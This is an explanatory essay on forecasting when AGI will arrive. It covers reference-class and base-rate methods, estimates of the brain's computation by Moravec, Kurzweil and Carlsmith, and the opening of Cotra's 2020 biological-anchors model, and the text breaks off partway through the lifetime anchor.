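# Biological anchors and base rates in forecasts of when AGI will arrive

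## Base rates, reference classes and how superforecasters use them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. People have tried for decades to forecast when it will arrive, but they have no direct precedent to work from. One method uses a biological anchor, which is an estimate of how much computation a human brain performs or some other natural process used. Forecasters then estimate when computers will offer as much. In another method, forecasters collect past projects or technologies that resemble AGI in some respect, count how often they succeeded and how long they took, and apply the results to AGI.

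The historical method comes from the psychology of judgement, where it has a fairly exact vocabulary and some experimental support, mostly from questions about world politics. Much of the argument over biological anchors is about whether that vocabulary applies to them at all.

### The curriculum project

The standard example concerns a school textbook. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) tells the story, and a LessWrong post, *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, reproduces the passage. In 1976 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was working with a team in Israel on a high-school curriculum about judgement and decision making. About a year into the work, he asked everyone at a meeting to write down how many months the team would need to finish a complete draft for the Ministry of Education. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked one member, an expert in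 curriculum development, to recall other teams that had built a curriculum where none existed, and to say how long they had taken to finish from the same stage.

The expert said, with some discomfort, that about 40% of those teams had given up. He could not think of any among the rest that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He also could not name any advantage the present team had over the others, and he thought it was slightly below average in resources and potential. The team carried on as before and finished about eight years later.

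The other teams are the reference class, the set of past cases in which a forecaster counts outcomes. The base rate is how often an outcome occurred in that set, and the base rate of failure here was about 40%. Someone who forecasts from such a record takes the outside view. The team members had taken the inside view, which means forecasting from the details of the case at hand. They knew how many chapters they planned and how long the first two had taken, and the more cautious among them probably added a few months.

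In *Beware the 'inside view'*, a later retelling, Kahneman explains why the team's estimates were too optimistic. The first chapters were easier than the later ones, and the team wrote them when its commitment was at its peak. Nobody could foresee the particular divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic troubles that would delay the work. Each was improbable, but over a long project the chance that something of the kind would happen was high. Other teams had run into similar troubles, so their completion times already included such delays. The expert knew how long those teams had taken, but he had not connected that knowledge to his own written estimate, which fell in the same optimistic range as everyone else's.

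The figures in the two accounts match, apart from some loose rounding. Kahneman and Lovallo report a 40% failure rate and a few lines later call it "an even chance of failure", and Kahneman's retelling has six more years of work, although the expert had said at least seven. A more serious weakness is that the expert relied on memory. He could think of "quite a few" teams and knew several in detail, but nobody recorded how many there were. Kahneman concedes that the survey fell short of scientific standards. He also calls the close match between the forecast and the eight years a fluke, which should not count as evidence for the outside view. He argues more generally that a forecaster who chooses the reference class well will at least learn roughly where the answer lies, and that the team's own estimates were far off.

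Planners have since turned the idea into a formal procedure, reference class forecasting, which uses written records. Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes its first use in project management, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh, and compares cost data for transport projects from the previous 70 years. In the simplest version, which Collins describes in *The outside view*, the forecast for a new project is the mean completion time of the past ones.

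### Starting from the class, then adjusting

A forecaster usually knows something about a case besides the class it belongs to. Kahneman gives the example of guessing a woman's height. If you know only that she lives in New York City, your best guess is the average height of women there. If you then learn that her son is the starting centre of his high-school basketball team, your best guess rises. Kahneman calls the first guess the baseline prediction. For the curriculum team, the baseline was a 40% chance of failure and seven to ten years to finish if it succeeded. The forecast should have been slightly worse than that because of the expert's remark about the team's resources.

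The political scientist Philip Tetlock describes the same habit in superforecasters, the most accurate forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, which he led with the psychologist Barbara Mellers. In *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters*, Tetlock and Gardner (2015) write that superforecasters ask, "How often do things of this sort happen in situations of this sort?" They ask this even about events that seem unique, such as the hunt for the militia leader Joseph Kony or the standoff between a new socialist government in Athens and Greece's creditors. Tetlock and Gardner consider uniqueness a matter of degree, so forecasters can nearly always find a reference class to start from.

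AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* summarizes the forecasting method in Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*. The forecaster breaks the question into smaller ones where that helps. She takes the outside view of each part, and of the whole question if she can, and only then adjusts cautiously for the particulars. She looks for other people's perspectives, repeats the process until further effort is no longer worthwhile, and combines her models and reference classes. A good forecaster may therefore use several base rates for one question and make a forecast that differs noticeably from all of them.

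There is no formula for the size of the adjustment. Tetlock and Gardner tell a story about the economist Larry Summers, who would double an employee's estimate of how long a task would take and then move to the next larger unit, so that an hour became two days. The correction factor is a joke, but the reasoning is sound enough. Summers starts by expecting lateness because employees in general run late, and he would change his correction for someone who surprised him by delivering on time.

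### The evidence from the tournaments

The Good Judgment Project competed from 2011 to 2015 in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a research agency of the US government. Volunteers gave probabilities for events such as a Russian missile test by a certain date. The organisers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between forecast and reality:

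B = Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the probability a forecaster gave to outcome i, and oᵢ is 1 if that outcome occurred and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. In an example from *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015), a forecaster who gives 75% to an outcome that then occurs scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. Someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5 each time, which is a useful baseline for comparing other scores.

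The Project beat its rivals every year by a wide margin. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues credit five things: spotting talent, training people in probabilistic reasoning, putting them in teams, grouping the best forecasters into elite teams, and using new algorithms to combine the forecasts. Base rates were only one topic in the training, so the Project's victory on its own is poor evidence that they help. The training deserves a closer look because the Project assigned people to it at random.

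Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, followed the training through all four years. It never took more than an hour. It taught people to use comparison classes (the Project's usual term for reference classes), to average independent estimates, to consult statistical models, to update on new evidence and to watch for common biases. Lower scores are better:

| Tournament year | Mean Brier score, no training | Mean Brier score, probability training | Improvement |
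|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

Chang and colleagues summarise the gain as 6 to 11%, though their own result for the second year is 12%. This is a good result for less than an hour's instruction, but it is a modest change in absolute terms, and it measures the effect of the whole training package. In the first year the Project gave another group a course on scenarios, which taught them to imagine plausible futures, question assumptions and identify the main causes at work. Chang and colleagues list no lesson on comparison classes in that course, yet the group improved by 11%. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) found probability training somewhat better than scenario training in a larger sample that included people working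 in teams. Still, some of the benefit evidently came from getting people to think carefully, whichever method they were taught.

The evidence on comparison classes in particular comes from the fourth year, when trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which of ten principles from the course they had used in explaining a forecast. Chang and colleagues compared the accuracy of forecasts citing each principle. Forecasts whose explanations cited comparison classes had the best mean score, 0.17 (lower is better). Those citing mathematical models and those citing the choice of questions worth the effort came next, both at 0.26. Forecasts with explanations from untrained forecasters averaged 0.49. Chang and colleagues describe these scores as standardised against how everyone did on the same question, so they can be used to rank the principles but not to calculate a percentage gain.

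This evidence is encouraging but weaker than the training result, because forecasters reported their own reasoning and chose when to cite a comparison class, which they did in only 580 of 6,714 explanations. The association may not be causal, since the people who cited one may have been better forecasters anyway. In the same data, forecasts tagged with "post-mortem analysis" scored worst of all, and Chang and colleagues suspect that this is because people normally write post-mortems after getting something wrong. A similar selection effect could make comparison classes look more useful than they are, if people cite them mainly when a good one is available. Chang and colleagues also think it would go too far to say that the other principles played no role, since their design could not separate the principles' effects.

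The tournaments' questions were also short-term. In the first two years the Project's forecasters answered 199 questions, which stayed open for between two and 418 days, with an average of 102. Even over these periods, forecasts became much more accurate as the event approached. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues looked at second-year questions that ran for at least a month. Untrained people working alone scored 0.46 in the first week of a question and 0.26 in the last (lower is better). Superforecasters, the top 2% of the previous year, were far better throughout, but they also improved, from 0.25 to 0.07.

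These results can't be extended to forecasts decades ahead without further argument, and Tetlock doesn't extend them that far. AI Impacts quotes him as saying that he sees no evidence that anyone can predict geopolitics or economics ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious", and that in his earlier research experts' accuracy fell towards chance at about five years. He and Gardner advise readers not to try to forecast the winner of a presidential election twelve years ahead. Some things change slowly enough to be predicted further ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, examined forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years on matters that seldom change, and found that specialists beat generalists at predicting nuclear proliferation. They think predictability declines over time at a rate that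 varies by subject, but nobody has measured that rate for AGI.

### Two meanings of "anchor"

Kahneman says that the baseline prediction should be "the anchor for further adjustments", meaning a starting estimate that a forecaster chooses deliberately because it is informative. "Anchor" has the same meaning in "biological anchor".

Kahneman and his collaborator Amos Tversky also gave the word "anchor" another, probably better-known, meaning. Anchoring in this sense is a bias in which people tend to stay too close to the number they start from, even when it has little or nothing to do with the question. Kahneman and Lovallo come near this usage when they write that the inside view "anchors predictions on plans and scenarios". The curriculum team started from its own outline and adjusted its forecast by a few months, when the record of other teams justified an adjustment of several years.

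A figure can therefore be called an anchor whether or not it is a good starting point. A person could have started from either the curriculum expert's seven to ten years or the team's two years and adjusted from there. A forecaster who starts from the brain's computation has an anchor in the deliberate sense. If that figure turns out to be a poor guide to when AGI will arrive, she also has the anchoring bias, and she will have trouble noticing it because adjusting too little from a bad starting point looks just like adjusting cautiously from a good one.

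### Four conditions for a fair base rate

None of these authors gives a test for when to trust a base rate, but their cases suggest one, synthesized in the following list.

1. The class contains several cases, and someone has counted them.
2. The forecaster knows how each case turned out, failures included.
3. The cases resemble the new one in whatever drives the outcome.
4. The forecaster chose the class before seeing what answer it would give.

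The curriculum project does well on most of these. Kahneman asked his question before anyone in the room knew the answer, which surprised even the expert who gave it. The other teams had presumably written about other subjects, but that hardly mattered, because they had faced the same kind of work from the same stage, with the same exposure to illness, delay and fading interest. The expert also knew which teams had failed. If Kahneman had asked only about finished textbooks, he would have heard "seven to ten years" and missed the 40% chance of never finishing. Projects still under way raise a similar problem, because leaving out a team now in its twelfth year makes the class look faster than it is. The main weakness is that nobody wrote down a count. Flyvbjerg's transport projects are much stronger in that respect.

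A base rate depends on the choice of reference class. Chang and colleagues illustrate this in a footnote about the 2002 American intelligence estimate, which stated with high confidence that Iraq possessed weapons of mass destruction. At the time of the invasion, 8 of the world's 194 countries had nuclear weapons or were suspected of having them, about 4%. Counting chemical and biological weapons as well, the figure was 26 of 194, or 13%. Among countries in the Middle East alone, it was 3 of 18, or 17%. An analyst could pick whichever rate best supported a view they already held, and a reader couldn't detect this from the arithmetic. Statisticians and philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it gets harder when the event has no precedent.

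The same numbers show that the conditions conflict, because narrowing the class to get closer cases also leaves fewer of them. The Middle Eastern countries were presumably more like Iraq in what leads a government to seek such weapons, but there were only 18 of them. One more country with weapons would have raised their rate from 17% to 22%, while one more nuclear power anywhere in the world would have raised the worldwide rate from 4% to barely 5%.

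The footnote opens with the question of how often a country without such weapons acquires them within a given time, but its figures are for how many countries had them, which is a different outcome. The example is still useful, because the lesson for the analysts did not depend on picking the right class. None of the three gives a rate near certainty. The choice among defensible classes matters less when they give roughly the same answer. If they disagree by a factor of ten, the forecaster has learned mainly that the base rate is uncertain.

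A base rate that only partly meets one of these conditions may still be better than none. Forecasters disagree about whether the brain's computation is a base rate in this sense.

### The form of a biological forecast

Forecasts based on biological anchors measure computation in FLOP and FLOP/s. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A machine that runs at 10¹³ FLOP/s for a day (86,400 seconds) performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The two units are easy to confuse because estimates for the brain are usually rates, while training compute is a total. It counts all the FLOP that developers use to produce an AI model, but not those used to run it afterwards. The figures vary so widely that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

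Forecasts also differ in what they predict. Some predict AGI, which is defined by what a system can do. Others predict transformative AI (TAI), which is defined by an effect on the world at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Some surveys define that effect by economic growth. AGI and TAI may arrive at different times, because AGI could exist for a while before it changed the world that much, and a narrower system could conceivably do so without being AGI.

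With these terms in hand, a biological timeline forecast has three parts:

- an amount of computation, R, that AGI is supposed to require, with a biological quantity as the starting estimate;
- a curve, C(t), for the computation available to AI developers in year t;
- the premise that AGI arrives at about the time when C(t) reaches R.

Suppose available computation stands at C₀ in year t₀ and doubles every d years. The curves then meet in year

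t* = t₀ + d × log₂(R / C₀)

Because t* depends on the logarithm of R, even a large error in R doesn't move the date very far. A tenfold error shifts it by about 3.3 doubling times. This is a large part of the method's appeal, because any estimate for the brain is bound to be very uncertain.

An early example is the forecast that the roboticist Hans Moravec published in 1988. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) retells it in an imaginary dialogue that criticizes the whole approach. Moravec studied the retina to estimate how much the brain computes and arrived at 10¹³ operations per second. He extended the historical graph of computer speeds, found that supercomputers would reach that figure by about 2010, and concluded that strong AI, as people then called AGI, should arrive around then. Yudkowsky's fictional Moravec adds that even two tenfold errors in the same direction would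 shift the estimate by only about seven years, which implies that computing power doubles roughly every year.

That reassurance applies only to errors in R, not to the premise about arrival. An ordinary reference class forecast predicts the same kind of quantity that the record contains. If other teams took seven to ten years, this one probably will too. A biological forecaster has to turn a quantity of computation into a date, and only the premise about arrival allows that step. Yudkowsky objects that the date depends on how much computing power there is, how much people know about cognition and algorithms, and how much computing power AGI would take at a given level of knowledge. A forecaster can read the first of these off a graph, but Yudkowsky argues that we know very little about the other two. R would then not be a fixed number. It would start at an unknown value and fall as people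 learned more about how to build a mind, and it might still be far above the computing power available in the year when computers matched the brain. By Yudkowsky's account, supercomputers reached Moravec's speed in 2008, slightly ahead of schedule, and 2010 passed without strong AI.

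## Estimating the brain's compute, and the first AI dates drawn from it

Moravec derived his figure of 10¹³ operations per second from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Neuroscientists understand the retina better than most other parts of the nervous system. Moravec also worked on robot vision, so he knew from experience how much computing some of the retina's jobs took.

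### From the retina to the whole brain

About a million nerve fibres run from the retina to the brain. Each reports on its own small patch of the image, mostly on whether there is an edge there or something moving. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, puts the cost of one such detection at about 100 computer instructions, and reckons that the retina gets through about ten images a second. For the whole retina this gives

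10⁶ fibres × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ operations per second

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that for his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, he scaled up from the retina to the brain by counting neurons, and got 10¹³. He must have assumed the brain had about 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. For his 1998 book, *Robot*, he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so the estimate rose to 10¹⁴.

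Joe Carlsmith revisited this calculation in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He found that the factor for scaling from the retina to the whole brain could be anywhere from a thousand, based on neuron counts, to a million, based on synapse counts. Moravec's 10⁹ for the retina could therefore become anywhere from 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the brain. Even scaling by weight is uncertain, because Moravec took the retina to weigh 0.02 grams and another author puts it at 0.4 grams.

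Moravec's figure of 10⁹ for the retina is open to question, because the retina also anticipates motion, adapts to changes in light, and suppresses vision while the eye jumps from one point to another. Carlsmith looked at two neural networks trained to predict the signals of individual retinal cells. Running them at the scale of a whole retina would take roughly 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure. The whole brain would then need between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

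Carlsmith gives these higher estimates little weight, and his reasons seem good. Predicting exactly when a cell will fire is a different and probably harder task than finding edges. The researchers also had not shown that their networks needed to be so large. One network processed black-and-white images of 50 by 50 pixels, yet used about as much computation as programs that recognise objects in much larger colour pictures. Still, Moravec's method now gives estimates from 10¹² to 10²⁰, depending on what one thinks the retina does and how one scales it up.

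### Synapses multiplied by firing rate

A more common method is to count signals. Neurons communicate through brief electrical pulses called spikes. When a spike reaches a synapse, the junction between two neurons, it nudges the voltage of the receiving neuron up or down, and a neuron whose voltage gets high enough fires a spike of its own. Carlsmith's version of the sum runs as follows:

- The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, which makes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
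- An average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second.
- If it takes one FLOP to add the effect of a spike to the receiving neuron's voltage, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

He then allows up to 100 FLOP per spike, in case synapses do something more complicated, which raises the top of the range to 10¹⁷.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil had made a similar estimate in 1999. He assumed 10¹⁴ connections, which is also Carlsmith's lower figure, but multiplied them by 200 calculations a second each, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but they cannot all sustain that rate at once. Carlsmith cites an estimate that if neurons in the cortex averaged only 1.8 spikes a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 a second they would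 use more than the whole body does.

So Kurzweil's rate was probably at least a hundred times too high. His total still falls inside Carlsmith's range, because Carlsmith allows for up to 100 FLOP where Kurzweil counted a single calculation. Many published estimates multiply the same few quantities. Carlsmith warns that their rough agreement means little, because a flaw in the basic approach would make them all wrong.

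### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four ways of estimating the brain's compute. The mechanistic method is based on counting spikes, and the functional method on scaling up from a part of the brain, as Moravec did. The limit method is based on the brain's energy supply, and the communication method on how fast the brain moves information.

| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
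|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Spikes, synapses and simple models of neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional | Moravec's retina figure | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Functional | Neural networks that predict retinal cells | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Functional | Image classifiers compared with the visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Limit | Energy needed to erase information | at most 10¹⁹ to 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication | Comparison with a graphics chip | 10¹⁴ or less |
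| Communication | Comparison with supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith's comparison with the visual cortex relies on some bold guesses. An efficient image classifier uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to sort ten pictures a second. For his high estimate, he assumes that a classifier as good as a person would need 1,000 times as much compute and would do 1% of the work of the primary visual cortex. That region has 0.3% to 3% of the brain's neurons, so scaling up by neuron count gives 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain. He admits that the factor of 1,000 is "basically just pulled out of thin air".

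The limit method uses Landauer's principle from physics, which implies that erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each useful step in the brain erases at least one bit, and one FLOP is enough to replace each step, then 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s is enough for the whole brain.

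Both of those assumptions could fail. A computer can in theory work without erasing anything, and the principle sets no limit on how much a brain that worked this way could compute. Carlsmith is more persuaded by how inefficient the brain is. A single spike in the cortex uses at least ten billion times the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, which is hard to reconcile with a brain that computes anywhere near the physical limit.

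For communication, Carlsmith reports a rough comparison between the brain and the V100, a graphics chip that performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. The chip moves data at least ten times as fast as the brain, so perhaps it also computes at least as fast. But storing one number for every synapse would take thousands of V100s, so a comparison based on memory would give a far higher estimate of the brain's compute. Carlsmith hasn't checked these numbers closely and puts little weight on them.

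He concludes that it is more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. He gives a probability below 10% that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed. Both are personal judgements. He says that he is not a neuroscientist, that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures.

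Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is a soft upper bound, an amount that would probably be enough to match the brain's abilities, though less may do. He compares his task to working out how many bricks a bridge needs when the only example is an old bridge over the same river. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 will do, but a better engineer might manage with far fewer. He doesn't claim that the brain literally performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. His estimate also leaves out memory and the speed of moving data, which a real machine would need too. He warns that even if he is right, AI systems as capable as the brain may not arrive soon, because somebody still has to create them.

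### Where the spread comes from

Much of the disagreement is about how much of a neuron's behaviour a model has to reproduce. Carlsmith calculates how much compute several neuron models would need to simulate 10¹¹ neurons. For instance, a model by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 FLOP to simulate a neuron for a millisecond, which is 13,000 FLOP/s per neuron, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain.

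| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|
| Simple unit of the kind used in artificial neural networks | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich's model, which reproduces many known firing patterns | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model, which simulates the flow of ions through the cell membrane | 10¹⁷ |
| Deep neural network trained to imitate a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron | 10²¹ |
| The detailed simulation itself | perhaps 10²⁴ |

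In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that a still more detailed model, simulating the brain molecule by molecule, would take 10⁴³ FLOP/s. Hardly anyone thinks intelligence requires that much detail, but it is hard to say how much it does require. Carlsmith noticed that some experts start from simple models and want evidence before adding anything, while others start from the full complexity of the cell and want evidence before leaving anything out. Because there is so little evidence either way, people tend to stay close to their starting assumptions.

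A working simulation of a small animal would help researchers estimate the brain's compute, because they could remove details one at a time and see which ones affected its behavior. Neuroscientists have had a map of the connections among the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of conditions.

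Carlsmith also tries the counting method on a chip whose speed we know, the V100, which has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Counting one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, about 200,000 times what the chip can do. Someone who counts synapses without knowing how the brain uses them could overestimate the brain's compute in the same way, or underestimate it by choosing a model too crude to do what the brain does at any speed. On balance, Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower figures stronger, partly because neurons are noisy and the brain seems to use many of them to represent the same thing.

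The rest of the spread comes from what people mean by "matching" the brain. If a machine only has to perform the same tasks, by any method, it could need much less computation than the brain uses, though nobody knows how much less. If it must also work like a brain inside, the estimate depends on how close the likeness has to be, and demanding a very close one leads to figures like 10⁴³. A third standard is a machine that engineers could realistically find through design or training. Forecasting AGI requires an estimate for this last standard, which Carlsmith leaves open. Training a system takes far more computation than running it, and his colleague Ajeya Cotra addressed training in her 2020 model.

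### Turning the figures into dates

Moravec had been making such forecasts since the 1970s. The table compares them using his memoir. The 1988 row also uses a sentence from *Mind Children* that the AI researcher Paul Christiano quotes in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*.

| Written | Operations per second | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, built in a project on the scale of Apollo | mid-1980s |
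| Late 1970s | 10¹² | Supercomputer, with the effort that went into weapons laboratories | late 1990s |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | $10 million supercomputer | before 2010 |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | $1,000 personal computer | by 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | $1,000 personal computer | about 2030 |

The requirement went up a hundredfold over this period, but most of the delay came from Moravec repeatedly lowering his expectations of what anyone would spend. In 1974 he imagined a few billion dollars, and by the mid-1980s he no longer expected anyone to fund even a supercomputer for AI. His two dates from 1988 are 20 years apart only because the later machine costs a ten-thousandth as much. For that to happen, the price of computing would have to halve about every 18 months.

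At that rate, Carlsmith's main range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ also corresponds to a 20-year spread in dates. A forecaster could therefore know the brain's compute exactly and still be wrong by 20 years because she assumed the wrong budget. The tenfold increase in Moravec's compute requirement between 1988 and 1998 should have delayed his date by five years, but it stayed at 2030 because, he explains, computing costs had begun to fall faster in the 1990s.

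Moravec's hardware forecasts did well. Several supercomputers could do more than 10¹³ operations a second by the early 2000s. In 2004 Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers into a machine that passed this mark and cost about $6 million, so the $10 million supercomputer he forecast arrived about six years early. By Moravec's account, the 2008 date in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* is too late. In 2020 a V100 graphics chip, with a peak speed of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, cost about $10,000. That is 10¹³ FLOP/s per $1,000, ten years ahead of Moravec's date. The comparison makes his forecast look slightly better than it was, because it uses the chip's peak speed and a graphics chip is not a complete personal computer.

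Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy his 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second by 2023. In 2020 that much computing took about 200 V100s, or $2 million. The price would have had to fall by a factor of 2,000 in three years, halving about every three months, and it did not fall nearly that fast. Much of the error came from his very high firing rate. With the same number of synapses and one spike a second, his estimate would have been only 10¹⁴ calculations a second, which a single V100 could supply.

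AI was far from human level on both of the dates when Moravec's hardware became available. In 2004 the company Seegrid was building vehicles that steered themselves by sight using about 10⁹ operations a second, which Moravec rated as about the brainpower of a guppy. He points out that robotics researchers had no access to the supercomputers, so 2004 was a poor test of what 10¹³ operations a second could do for AI.

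By 2020 researchers had much more computing power and were getting better results. Image classifiers could sort pictures into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people, although small changes to a picture could still fool them. No system could do anything like the full range of human cognitive work. Yet the Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, ran at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, above the top of Carlsmith's main range for the brain's compute. If he is right about that range, at least one computer was already fast enough to run a human-level mind, but nobody knew how to program or train such a mind.

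### What Moravec actually predicted

Whether this counts against Moravec depends on what he forecast. Yudkowsky's dialogue portrays him as expecting strong AI around 2010, and several commenters objected. Christiano called this portrayal uncharitable and probably a misreading. The 1988 sentence Christiano quotes is about when "a humanlike computer" would be affordable, and from the surrounding text he took Moravec to expect major effects from AI sometime between 2010 and 2030, with wide error bars.

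The writer gwern went further, reading Moravec as predicting only that cheap hardware would arrive in the 2020s. On this reading, Moravec treated the hardware as a precondition for the research and did not commit to how long the research would take. Yudkowsky replied that by 1998 Moravec may have revised an argument he had made more rashly in 1988. His point is fair, because gwern's dates match the abstract of *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), which has the required hardware reaching cheap machines in the 2020s.

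One reader of Moravec's *Mind Children* cited the phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years" as a forecast of human-level machines by 2028. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo went back and skimmed the book, and thought the phrase referred to the computing power of a personal computer. He did find Moravec saying that machines would surpass people in every important way within 50 years, or by 2038.

None of the passages they quote gives 2010 as the date for human-level AI, and Moravec's recollection makes that reading hard to defend. He says that by the time he wrote the book, he no longer expected anyone to build a supercomputer for AI, and he remembers the date he drew from it as 2020 or 2030, based on a $10,000 machine. Yudkowsky seems to have used the supercomputer's date as the date for AI's arrival.

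But gwern reads Moravec as more cautious than he was. In his memoir, Moravec promises to tell how his expectations about the arrival of human-level robotic intelligence evolved, and every date he then gives is for hardware. In the 1998 book, he writes that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power". Yudkowsky's main objection, that computing power alone can't date AGI, therefore applies to something Moravec did believe, even if the year is wrong.

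Elsewhere Moravec seems to have left a longer gap between adequate hardware and human-level AI. According to the line under the headline of his magazine article *Rise of the Robots* (about 1999), robots would start to rival human intelligence by 2050, using computers that perform 10¹⁴ instructions a second. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by about 2030, which would leave some 20 years to develop human-level AI on that hardware. An editor may have written the line, but if it reflects Moravec's view, the date he forecast for AI has not yet passed.

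## Cotra's 2020 model: six biological estimates of the compute needed

Moravec estimated what it would take to run a mind but left open how anyone would make one. Cotra (2020) took up that second problem in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asking when an AI developer could first afford the computation to train a transformative model. By this she meant a single AI model whose copies, working in large numbers, would amount to transformative AI. She pictured such AI increasing economic growth about tenfold, from roughly 3% a year to 30%.

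Cotra released her report, which runs to more than 200 pages, as a draft. In the accompanying post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the particular numbers were "very much in flux". The report still became influential. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, wrote in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* that he found it the most informative forecast of transformative AI.

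### From running a brain to training one

A neural network contains many adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, developers run it on an example, measure how far its output was from what they wanted, and nudge the parameters in the direction that would have reduced the error, then repeat with the next example. The standard method for adjusting the parameters is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Because the network runs again for each example, training compute is roughly the compute needed to run it for one second multiplied by the number of seconds of experience it gets.

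AI models train on far more experience than a person gets. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, trained on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which would take a person about 3,000 years to read. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota played for the equivalent of 7,000 years. DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar, played for the equivalent of 400,000 years, while human professionals reach that level in a few years. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, training GPT-3 on the sort of computer that can run it would take tens to hundreds of years.

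Besides the brain's speed, the forecaster therefore needs to know how much experience a brain-sized model would take. Cotra again looked to biology for a starting point, since the process that produced the human brain might indicate how much computation a similar result requires. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, "the compute that trained the brain" has no single meaning, because it depends on how long you think the training lasted and how much computation was going on at each moment. If the training was one person's childhood and youth, you count one brain for about 32 years. If it was evolution, you count every animal with neurons over hundreds of millions of years, and the total is about 10¹⁷ times as large.

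Cotra used both readings and added four estimates that start from the brain's speed and take the amount of experience mostly from AI research. Epoch AI points out that these four estimate what it would take to train a model as good as the brain, and that most of them don't correspond to any biological process. All six assume 2020 algorithms and a few years of effort to apply them. Cotra dealt with later improvements separately, when she worked out what developers could afford.

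### The lifetime anchor

Cotra took the brain's speed as 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, close to Carlsmith's central figure, and assumed that a person needs about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity:

10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

This is only ten times the computation used for AlphaStar, which cost about $1 million to train. If the figure were right as it stands, somebody could have trained transformative AI for about $10 million.

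Cotra made two adjustments. First she multiplied the figure by about 1,000, to reach 10²⁷. She had several reasons for expecting a machine to need more computation than a child. Existing models already used far more data than a person gets in a lifetime, yet were nowhere near transformative. Babies may also be born with some grasp of faces, objects or the structure of language, which engineers would have to build in or the model would have to learn. She also drew on a comparison which found that human inventions typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make as their natural counterparts. She says she chose the exact factor "somewhat arbitrarily".

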